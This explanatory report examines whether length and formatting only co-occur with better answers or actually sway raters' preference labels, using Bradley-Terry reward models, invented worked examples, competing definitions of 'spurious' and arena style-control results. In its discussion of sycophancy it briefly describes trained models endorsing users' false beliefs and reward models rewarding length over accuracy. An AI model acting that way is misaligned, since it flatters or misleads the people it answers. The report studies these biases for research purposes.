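# Spurious correlation and genuine but unwanted influence of style on human preference labels

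## Two ways style can become linked to human choices

Companies train chatbots and other language models partly on human choices. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Longer answers, and answers with more headings and bullet points, tend to win these comparisons. Length, formatting and tone make up an answer's style, while its content is what it says and how accurate, complete and relevant it is.

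Style can become linked to winning in two ways. In the co-occurrence case, better answers happen to be longer, so raters who care only about content end up choosing long answers, but changing the length alone would not change their choices. In the influence case, length itself sways raters, who would have chosen differently if the same content had been written in fewer words. Researchers disagree about whether "spurious" describes both cases or only co-occurrence. The distinction matters either way, because the two cases can produce identical counts of wins and losses yet respond in opposite ways to the usual remedies of more data and better models.

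### From choices to scores

Preference labels usually influence a language model through a second model, called a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train the reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores. If length raises the score, this last step will tend to make answers longer.

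Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give the two answers scores r₁ and r₂. Then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), so its unit is log-odds.

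Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for 10%. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out. Anything that adds the same amount to the reward of both answers cancels out, so a dull topic or a hard question cannot by itself favour either one. Training can attach a reward only to features that differ between the two answers, such as length.

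The formula does not include a rater's reasons for choosing one response over another. A label records one person's comparative judgment, made under particular conditions. It does not directly measure quality, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. A reward model can therefore fit these judgments very well and still be a poor measure of something else the developer wanted it to measure, such as accuracy.

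### Causal terms

An intervention sets one feature directly and leaves everything that depends on it free to change. For example, an experimenter can intervene on length by cutting the padding from a long answer, keeping every claim, and showing the result to raters. Counting how often long answers won in an existing dataset is not an intervention, because those answers may also have differed in many other ways from the answers they were compared with.

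Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw the standard set-up as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine rewards that the rater assigns internally and nobody observes, and those rewards determine the label. For questions about style it helps to split each answer into content and style, and to give a place to the rater's impression, meaning their belief about how good the content is:

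```
prompt      →  content, style
content     →  style, impression
style       →  impression, label
impression  →  label
```

A prompt that asks for a table affects both what the answer contains and how it looks. Content affects style because more material takes more words. Style affects the rater's impression if tidy headings make an answer look better researched than it is. The direct arrow from style to label represents raters who like headings or find numbered steps easier to use, whatever they believe about the content.

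Content is a common cause of style and label here. In the co-occurrence case, neither arrow that leaves style is present, but long answers still win more often than short ones because rich content makes answers both longer and more likely to win. The influence case requires at least one of those arrows. The impression is a mediator, a variable that lies on a path between a cause and its effect.

The total effect of style is how much changing the style changes an answer's chance of winning, through all paths. The direct effect is the change that remains when the mediators stay fixed. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which affect hiring, but a discrimination suit concerns only whether sex affects the decision directly. Pearl also considers a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood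 clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote clots, so the two effects can cancel out in the total. Similarly, headings might make an answer look well researched but also irritate the reader, with little net change in votes.

Isolating an indirect effect is harder, because holding a variable fixed cannot block a direct arrow. Pearl's solution is to switch off the other paths, which leaves a path-specific effect. For example, the effect of style through raters' impression alone is the change in their choices if they read the plain version of an answer but formed the impression that the formatted version would have given them. Experimenters can rarely create such a situation, but the idea matters because someone may want a reward model to ignore formatting that misleads raters about content and still reward formatting that helps them read.

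Length is harder to isolate than bold type, because telling a writer to produce a longer answer usually produces more content as well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of it, because people often favour detailed answers and detail takes space. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly observe that answers are rarely both complete and succinct. If a rater prefers the longer version because it has an extra piece of evidence, the choice does not show that length influenced the rater. Throughout this report, "changing style alone" therefore means that the claims, evidence and errors stay the same.

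### Two invented worlds

The following numbers are invented. Every pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and one of the two is more accurate.

In world A, the longer answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs. Raters pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. The longer answer therefore wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs.

In world B, length and accuracy are unrelated, so the longer answer is more accurate in exactly half the pairs. It wins 95% of the time when it is more accurate and 53% of the time when it is not. Its overall win rate is again 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 74%.

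A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer does best by giving the longer answer a fixed bonus that reproduces the 74%. That bonus is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 log-odds, in both worlds, so more data will not make models trained in the two worlds differ.

When accuracy is added as an input, the longer answer's lead is the length bonus plus the accuracy bonus if it is more accurate, and the length bonus minus the accuracy bonus if it is less accurate. In world A the two leads must be ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. An accuracy bonus of 2.20 and a length bonus of zero fit exactly. In world B the leads must be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. The length bonus is half their sum, 1.53, and the accuracy bonus is half their difference, 1.41.

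| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer is more accurate | 80% of pairs | 50% of pairs |
| Longer answer wins when more accurate | 90% | 95% |
| Longer answer wins when less accurate | 10% | 53% |
| Longer answer wins overall | 74% | 74% |
| Length bonus, length as the only input | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Length bonus, accuracy added | 0 | 1.53 |
| Longer answer wins when content is identical | 50% | about 82% |

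The last row shows the intervention, in which raters compare the same content at two lengths. In world A they have no basis for choosing and split evenly. In world B the longer version still gets its bonus of 1.53 and wins about 82% of the time. The length-only model predicts 74% for such a pair, so it overstates the effect of length in world A and understates it in world B.

The 82% estimate depends on the logistic formula, because world B as described contains no pairs with equal accuracy. If accuracy raised and lowered the percentages by equal amounts, rather than the log-odds, the estimate would be 74%, the midpoint of 95% and 53%. Only a test with matched content could show which estimate is right, but length has a large effect under either assumption.

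The length bonus in world B rises from 1.05 to 1.53 when accuracy is added to the model, even though length and accuracy are uncorrelated there and the length-only model had no confounding to correct. The length-only model averages the percentages (95 and 53 give 74) and then takes the log-odds, while the fuller model averages the log-odds themselves (2.94 and 0.12 give 1.53). The results differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an extreme example from medicine, in which a randomised treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, yet comparing the treated and untreated groups as wholes gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) restates the general point that adjusting an odds ratio for a risk factor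 can change it even without confounding. A change in the length coefficient when an analyst adds a measure of quality is therefore not, by itself, evidence that length was a proxy for quality.

Differences in percentage points do not have this defect. In both worlds the longer answer wins 74% of the time and the shorter 26%, a gap of 48 points. In world A the more accurate answer wins 90% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so length causes none of the gap. In world B the more accurate answer wins 47% of the time when shorter and 95% when longer, and the less accurate answer wins 5% when shorter and 53% when longer. Both increases are 48 points, so length causes the whole gap.

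### What more data and better features do

Better features and more data cure the co-occurrence case and entrench the influence case.

Removing the length bonus in World A takes both more pairs and a measure of accuracy. Without that measure, more pairs only make the estimate settle more closely on the wrong bonus of 1.05. With accuracy as an input, the model can learn from the 20% of pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate, because length and accuracy predict different winners there. The true length bonus is zero, and with 1,000 pairs the estimate has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 0.13. With 100,000 pairs the standard error falls to 0.013, and the estimated bonus is negligible.

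A real reward model has to infer accuracy from text, so correcting a spurious correlation is slower than the arithmetic suggests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related difficulty on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on text alone while varying how strongly the two qualities correlated in the training pairs. On new pairs with the same correlation, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs with the opposite correlation, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 of UltraFeedback as a whole, the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%. They attribute the loss to a shortage of informative pairs, not to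 an impossibility in principle. This supports the view that the effects of co-occurrence can be corrected, but a model can score nearly as well as before on familiar data even when they are far from corrected.

In world B the same improvements have the opposite effect. Adding accuracy raises the length bonus from 1.05 to 1.53, and increasing the number of pairs from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks its standard error from about 0.11 to 0.011. The result is a more precise estimate of a bonus that really is in the choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) derives a rate at which neural-network reward models of this type converge as comparisons accumulate. That convergence helps the developer only if the scores behind the choices are the ones the developer wants.

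Collecting labels from more people also does not help if they lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about tired or distressed raters. Disturbances that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even when each rater judges independently. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about raters' states and a plan for testing it, so it does not provide evidence that such shifts occur. The statistical argument also applies to a shared liking for length, whatever its cause.

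Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They assume unlimited data, a reward function that can take any form, and labels that fit the formula used in training. Under these assumptions, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction exactly when raters favour agreement on average, as measured by the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. On their analysis, sycophancy comes from the preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling.

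Their measure has to be adapted before it can be used for length, because an answer that agrees with a false belief already has bad content, while a long answer may or may not be accurate. The average log-odds in favour of the longer answer are positive in both invented worlds, 1.32 in A and 1.53 in B. In world A, all of the 1.32 comes from accuracy, so even a flawless reward model would give longer answers higher scores on average. A higher average score for longer answers therefore does not prove a length bonus. Testing for one requires checking whether the score changes when length changes and content stays the same.

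### Real data can contain both

A dataset can also combine both links. Suppose the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. It wins 92% of the time when it is more accurate and 32% when it is not, which again gives 74% overall. The more accurate answer now wins 92% of the time when it is longer and 68% when it is shorter, so length causes 24 points of the 48-point gap between the longer and shorter answers' win rates, and co-occurrence with accuracy accounts for the rest. A model given both accuracy and length learns a length bonus of 0.84. Under the logistic formula, the longer of two answers with identical content would then win about 70% of the time. Better features remove only the part of the link that comes from accuracy, so the part that comes from raters remains.

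The raw imbalance in actual datasets is often smaller than in these examples. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. The figure was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in a set built from votes on a technical forum, and 63.1% in a third set, whose labels came from an automatic procedure and so cannot reflect any rater's taste. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight skew towards length, so a small imbalance does not guarantee a small bonus after training. Singhal and colleagues also note that rewarding length may be legitimate when longer answers contain more information.

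Style can also influence some raters more than others, in ways that correlate with the questions they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask a model specialised questions, get long answers full of jargon, and prefer that style. Expertise is then a common cause of both the style of the answers they receive and their preference for it. A reward model trained on their labels may overestimate how much lay readers would like such answers, even though the experts' own preference is real.

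The two explanations can also predict almost the same choices. Suppose the longer answer in world A were the more accurate one in 99% of pairs instead of 80%. A rater who went only by accuracy would then favour the same answer as one who went only by length in nearly every pair, and estimating the length bonus with the same precision would take about 16 times as many pairs. Close agreement among raters would not show whether they were going by accuracy or length. In *JudgmentBench*, a study in which practising lawyers compared documents written by a language model, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues only loosely tied to quality.

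## What "spurious" means and whether a real influence can qualify

A researcher who calls length a spurious feature of preference labels may mean that length has no effect on raters, or that it has an effect that a reward model should ignore. In world B, where length itself sways raters, it can be spurious only in the second sense. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions, which give conflicting results for world B and sometimes odd results for world A.

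### Association without causation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, name coincidence and a shared cause as the usual explanations. Their example of a shared cause is the moon's phase, which affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and brightness therefore predict each other, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

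In world A, the longer answer wins 74% of pairs, so length helps predict the winner when accuracy can't be measured, but padding an answer does not make it more likely to win. In world B, a padded answer beats its unpadded version about 82% of the time. Length is therefore spurious in world A but not in world B, regardless of whether raters should prefer long answers.

Some researchers use a looser test that doesn't involve causes. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that any single input feature, such as a word, is spurious if it shifts the odds of the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines this proposal. Under it, length would be spurious in both worlds. Accuracy would be too if the rule extended beyond single words, since the more accurate answer wins 90% of pairs in world A and 71% in world B.

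Eisenstein objects that this test treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "amazing" and "pizza" may correlate with positive reviews, the latter because reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He also shows that a feature can affect the label without being correlated with it. This can happen with length too. The raters in the mixed dataset described earlier choose the longer answer 92% of the time when it is more accurate and 32% of the time when it is not. If longer answers were more accurate in only 30% of pairs, they would win 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 50% of the time. Length would look irrelevant in the win counts even though it was still changing votes.

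The causal definition also helps explain why people worry about spurious correlations. Eisenstein argues that non-causal links are less likely to hold in new data, because how often things occur together varies more between datasets than basic facts about language do. In world A, the link between length and winning would reverse if the longer answer were less accurate in most pairs. In world B, the link would hold despite any such change in the answers, because even a less accurate answer wins 53% of the time when it is longer, though the link might not hold with different raters.

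### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on "some aspect of the input data that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". The paper concerns tests in which someone changes one detail of a text, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks that a model's estimate of the sentiment stays the same.

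To make this precise, let X be the text and Z the feature that should not matter. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. Write f for the predictor. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that its output is the same for every such version of the text:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is length, padding or trimming an answer must not change its score. A reward model that scored only accuracy would meet this requirement in both worlds, but the model that best predicts choices in world B would fail it because of its length bonus of 1.53.

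This is a requirement on the model, and an analyst can impose it whether or not length affects raters. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a version that applies to any variable, including the label. That version does distinguish world A from world B, because raters' choices are invariant to length in A but not in B.

Veitch and colleagues then divide the text by its causal relations with the feature and the label. In their product-review example, Z is the reviewer's sentiment and the label records whether readers found the review helpful. The same division works for preference labels because raters, like these readers, judge from the text. One part of the text does not depend on Z, though it may influence the label. For length, this part is the content (the claims, evidence and errors). Another part depends on Z but does not influence the label, like the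 padding in world A. The remaining part depends on Z and influences the label, like the padding in world B.

A feature and a label can therefore be correlated because of a real effect that passes through the text. In the review example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. The correlation can also come from a shared cause, or from selection, where the feature and the label both affect which examples enter the dataset. Veitch and colleagues call deciding which of these links are spurious a "problem-specific judgement", which each analyst makes with a particular use in mind, and they do not restrict the term to non-causal links. An analyst could thus call length spurious in world B without misusing their terms, but would need a reason from outside the data.

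### Whether world B can be "purely spurious"

They do define one special case without referring to an analyst's purpose. An association is purely spurious if, once you know the feature and the part of the text that does not depend on it, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. For length, this means that you can predict the rater's choice as well from length and content as from length and the full text. The idea is that holding the feature fixed removes any non-causal link between it and the label. If content is then enough to predict the label, the feature's influence on the text did not affect the label.

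But holding length fixed also blocks length's real effect. In world B, the only facts about a pair that matter are which answer is longer and which is more accurate. The longer answer's chance of winning is 95% or 53%, depending on which is more accurate, and nothing else in the text improves the prediction. The condition therefore holds in world B, even though length is the whole reason that longer answers win more often there. It also holds in world A, so it does not distinguish the two worlds.

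The paper's appendix contains an even more extreme case, which Veitch and colleagues use to make a different point. The relevant text is a copy of the feature, and the label is a copy of that text. The feature fully determines the label, yet the condition holds because someone who knows the feature already knows the label.

The result also depends on how precisely the analyst measures length. Suppose raters in world B responded to the size of the gap in word count, but the dataset recorded only which answer was longer. The text would then contain information about the choice that the recorded variable missed, and the association would no longer be purely spurious. A more precise measurement would make it purely spurious again, even though the raters had not changed. For length, the condition is therefore a poor test of whether an influence is real.

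### What invariance protects against

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on new data. The new data must have the same causal relations and the same overall frequency of each label as the training data. The non-causal link between the feature and the label may differ, either because a common cause has become more or less frequent or because examples entered the dataset in a different way. The result also requires some further conditions. When readers or raters produce the label from the text, one of these is that the association between the feature and the label is purely spurious.

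Veitch and colleagues illustrated the benefit in an experiment with Amazon clothing reviews. They artificially linked star ratings to helpfulness by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews. Rating and helpfulness agreed in 30% of the training examples. On test data where they agreed in 80%, an ordinary model did worse than chance. Models trained with a penalty suited to this causal structure performed better under this shift, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

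The guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. A second theorem shows that the invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance among all predictors if the association is purely spurious and no value of the feature fully determines the label. This does not hold in general, because an invariant predictor leaves out any information that depends on the feature, "even when this information is useful in every domain."

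In World B, length stays useful for predicting choices. A model that uses only accuracy gives the more accurate answer a 71% chance of being chosen, and its average logarithmic penalty on new choices is 0.60. A model that also uses length has an average penalty of 0.44. A different mix of answers would change these figures, but length would still help predict the same raters' choices. If different raters disliked long answers, the causal relation between length and choice would have changed, and the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem gives a developer no reason to ignore an influence that persists among the same raters.

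World B meets the purely spurious condition, but the theorem's guarantee fails there. Suppose someone filters the data to keep only the pairs that the shorter answer won. The more accurate answer wins 71% of all pairs in world B but 90% of the remaining ones, because a short answer that won was usually the more accurate one. The best prediction from accuracy alone has therefore changed, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. The proof assumes that content and length are unrelated among examples with the same outcome, and a real effect of length breaks that assumption. The theorem requires "purely spurious" to mean that length has no effect, and the formal condition does not ensure this when length is fully measured.

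World A also fits the theory imperfectly. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by the feature is statistically independent of it, and they call this the main limitation of their work. In world A, accuracy does not depend on padding, but longer answers are more accurate in 80% of pairs. A score based only on accuracy would be perfectly invariant yet still higher on average for longer answers. Forcing long and short answers to have the same score distribution would therefore penalize accuracy. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much information in such cases.

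Equal scores for long and short answers would not prove invariance either. Fawkes and Evans show that an invariant predictor must pass certain tests of statistical independence, but that passing them does not limit how far a predictor can be from invariance. Their simplest example has one binary cause and one binary outcome, and it can be applied to votes. If long answers win exactly half of their comparisons with short ones of equal quality, it may be that no rater cares about length, or that half of the raters always choose the longer answer and the other half always choose the shorter one, so that length decides every vote.

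### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers have used "spurious" for two kinds of feature that need opposite treatment. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to the sentiment, even if famous directors mostly get good reviews. But readers need the word "not" to detect contradictions between sentences, even though models often rely on it too heavily. They write that a correlation that comes only from a common cause is clearly spurious, while one that comes from a causal effect is "not spurious per se".

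They describe features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. An irrelevant feature scores low on both. They call a feature necessary if it has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency.

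Both probabilities can be calculated for the invented worlds if we assume that neither extra length nor greater accuracy ever causes an answer to lose a vote. In world A, changing length never changes a choice, so both probabilities are zero. In world B, 74 of every 100 longer answers win. With the same content, 26 of those 74 would still have won as the shorter answer in their pair. The other 48 won because they were longer, so the probability of necessity is 48/74, or 0.65. Similarly, 74 of every 100 shorter answers lose, and 48 of those would have won as the longer answer, so the probability of sufficiency is also 0.65. The same method gives the figures for accuracy.

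| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length: necessity and sufficiency for winning | 0 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy: necessity and sufficiency for winning | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Spuriousness of length | 1 | 0.35 |
| Spuriousness of accuracy | 0.11 | 0.41 |

In world A, length is as spurious as a feature can be. In world B, raters respond slightly more to length than to accuracy, so length is the less spurious of the two. These classifications fairly describe what drives the labels, but few developers would accept them as a guide to what a reward model should measure.

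Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict for language, because context can modify the effect of almost any feature and so make every feature somewhat spurious. Applying the definition to preferences instead of contradictions raises a more serious problem. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on meaning, so a label that ignored a "not" would be wrong, and the correct label is also what the model is supposed to learn. A preference label only records what the rater chose, so a rater in world B who picks the longer answer has not mislabeled anything. The analysis by Joshi and colleagues shows that a model cannot predict these choices well without length, but not that the developer wants the model to predict them.

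### Spurious relative to a true reward

*Reward Bias Substitution* avoids this difficulty by leaving the label out of the definition. It assumes a true reward, R, which represents what the developer wants from answers. It also assumes a list of measurable surface features, such as length and tone, and a chosen collection of answers on which to assess them. A feature is spurious if the expected value of R does not vary with it, given the prompt and the other features on the list. Otherwise the feature is "structurally relevant".

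Length is spurious in world B if R is accuracy, because longer answers there are no more accurate than shorter ones. But length is relevant if R is whatever these raters prefer, and the same votes are consistent with both definitions of R.

Whether length is spurious in world A depends on which features are on the list. If the list includes accuracy, length adds nothing and is spurious. But the paper describes its features as surface attributes, and accuracy is not one. If accuracy is the true reward and the list has only surface features, longer answers have a higher expected reward in world A, so length is structurally relevant. The statistical definition then counts length as relevant in world A, where it has no effect on raters, even though it counts length as spurious in the world where it changes their votes.

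The paper partly addresses this problem by treating a causal version of the definition as more basic. In that version, a feature is spurious if no arrow runs directly from it to the true reward. The two versions agree only under further assumptions, including that there is no unobserved common cause. In world A, accuracy would be such a cause if it were missing from the list. If accuracy is the true reward, length is spurious in both worlds under the causal version.

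Real answers are harder to classify than invented ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* says that length affects the true reward directly, through comprehensiveness, and is also linked to it indirectly through hedging and sycophancy. Its definition would therefore usually class length as relevant, yet its own training experiment penalises length as a bias. The paper resolves this by treating any feature that a developer sets out to remove as "declared spurious". This is candid, but the classification then follows from the developer's decision and cannot justify it. Some of the conflict also arises because "length" here includes comprehensiveness, which is part of an answer's content.

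*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) moves between the two standards without noting the difference. It opens by warning about features, such as verbosity, that predict human labels "without tracking substantive quality". Length in world B fits that description. The paper's mathematical model, however, assumes that preferences depend only on "core" features and that spurious ones merely correlate with preferences in the training data. World B breaks this assumption. Moya and colleagues train models on pairs of answers that share their core features but differ in spurious ones, and they pick the winner of each pair at random. These random labels would match the behaviour of raters in world A, who would split evenly on such pairs, but would override the preferences of raters in world B, who would choose the longer answer about 82% of the time.

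The choice of standard matters less when the target is clear. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls length a "well-known spurious feature" in mathematical reasoning and tests whether reward models' scores change with it. The ordinary reward models in its comparison strongly disfavoured longer responses. The length of a proof or calculation does not affect whether it is correct, so length is spurious relative to correctness whether a model favours longer or shorter responses. It is harder to agree on the target for a request for advice or an explanation.

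### How researchers use the word

Explicit causal definitions are rare in practice. Bell and Wang searched for machine learning papers that used the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and found 713. They closely read 65 papers, some of which came from the bibliographies of others, to develop a set of categories. They then applied these to the rest of the search results, which gave them 287 relevant papers in total. Only 12 of the papers, or 4%, relied on a causal account. The others mostly justified the word "spurious" by one or more of four expectations about what a model should use:

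| Frame | Models should use correlations that | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

The counts come from the researchers' own reading of papers that already used these terms, so they show how authors justify the word "spurious", not how often such correlations occur. Still, the frames cover most of the reasons someone might give for removing length from a reward model, and they lead to different conclusions about world B.

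Generalizability is a reason to keep length if the model will serve the same raters, since length will still influence them, but it may be a reason to remove length if the users will be different people. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and point out that no correlation holds across every possible dataset. The relevant change is easier to name in world A, where a model that relied on length would fail wherever longer answers stopped being more accurate.

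Human-likeness gives the clearest defence of using length in world B, because raters there use it. The same standard counts against using length in world A, where raters do not. Bell and Wang doubt that resembling people is always a sensible goal, since developers often want systems that avoid human biases. Someone who objects to length in world B probably regards the raters' use of it as such a bias.

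Relevance depends on how one describes the task. Length is relevant to predicting which answer these raters will choose, but irrelevant to judging which answer is more accurate. Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It shows a person holding a fish, and its only label is "tench", the fish's species. The person counts as irrelevant purely because of the available labels.

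Harmfulness depends on the consequences. In world B, the less accurate answer wins 53% of the time when it is longer and 5% when it is shorter. Rewarding length can therefore favor less accurate answers, which could matter a great deal in medicine and very little in jokes. This frame also shows most clearly that researchers sometimes reject a correlation they accept as real. Bell and Wang discuss software that detects abusive messages. Much online abuse does mention minority groups, and Bell and Wang call that link stable and non-spurious. But a model that relies on it will also flag harmless messages in which people mention their own identity. The harm to those people is the reason to ignore the link, and it would be just as strong a reason if the correlation were causal.

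### Relative to the label or to the target

Removing a feature from the data can also change what a model measures. For its creative-writing task, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists 70 variables as spurious, including the density of short paragraphs and the number of punctuation marks in dialogue. Both could plausibly be part of what a reader enjoys in a story. The paper states that controlling for such variables "changes the dataset and thus the measurement target", and accepts the change so that a shortcut cannot explain its results. It adds that its method removes some differences in quality that correlate with the listed variables.

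The definitions give these results for length in the two worlds:

| Definition | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association without a causal link | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Purely spurious, with length fully measured (Veitch and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, despite the real effect |
| 1 minus the probability of sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | 1 | 0.35 |
| No direct effect on the true reward, if that is accuracy (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | Spurious | Spurious |
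| No direct effect on the true reward, if that is what raters prefer | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Four frames (Bell and Wang) | Spurious on most | Depends on the frame, the task and the users |

Most of the disagreement about world B is over whether "spurious" means spurious relative to the label or to the target. In world B, length is a real cause of the label, so it is spurious only relative to a target that excludes it, such as accuracy, and someone has to choose that target. In world A, the statistical claim that length does not affect raters is enough to call length spurious, and evidence about raters can confirm or refute that claim.

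## What records of votes can and cannot show

Arenas provide the most evidence about raters. These are public websites where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. The operators fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and publish a ranking of the models. Several operators have tried to separate style from content by adding terms for style to the formula. This shows how strongly style correlates with winning, but not whether style causes any of the wins.

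### Adding style to the formula

An ordinary arena ranking gives each model a single strength, β, which takes the place of an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 Chatbot Arena, then a project of the research group LMSYS, introduced a version called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the regression, which adapts a technique that Length-Controlled AlpacaEval had used to correct an automatic judge:

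log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is how far A exceeds B in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. It estimated the strengths and weights together. The strengths give the adjusted ranking, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features.

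LMSYS measured each lead as a proportion, (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the values for the two answers. A 20-token lead is therefore 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the leads so that the weights could be compared.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold, so a one-unit lead in length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111 and that of bold to 0.056, because longer answers tend to contain more of both. With all four features in the formula, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

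LMSYS called length a confounder, though it admitted that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". In the causal terms used earlier, length is a mediator here, because which model wrote an answer affects its length, which may then affect the vote. Adjusting for length isolates the model's direct effect on the vote only if nothing unmeasured affects both length and the vote, but content affects both. LMSYS gave the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It described its analysis as observational and said it looked forward to running randomised trials.

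In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and tone. They had a language model sort the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies had a weight of 0.029, neutral ones −0.026 and negative ones −0.043. The weight for emoji was close to zero, and length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of head-to-head votes.

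But very negative replies also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, the harsh tone was part of doing what the user asked. A mildly dismissive tone, meanwhile, might accompany a refusal to help. The weight for a tone therefore reflects both any preference for the tone itself and how well the reply served the user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive replies may simply be better ones.

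### Current practice

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. When it released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) reported that the style weights had stayed fairly stable. This makes a passing fashion an unlikely explanation for the weights, but both a spurious correlation and a genuine influence of style would produce stable weights as long as the mix of answers stayed the same.

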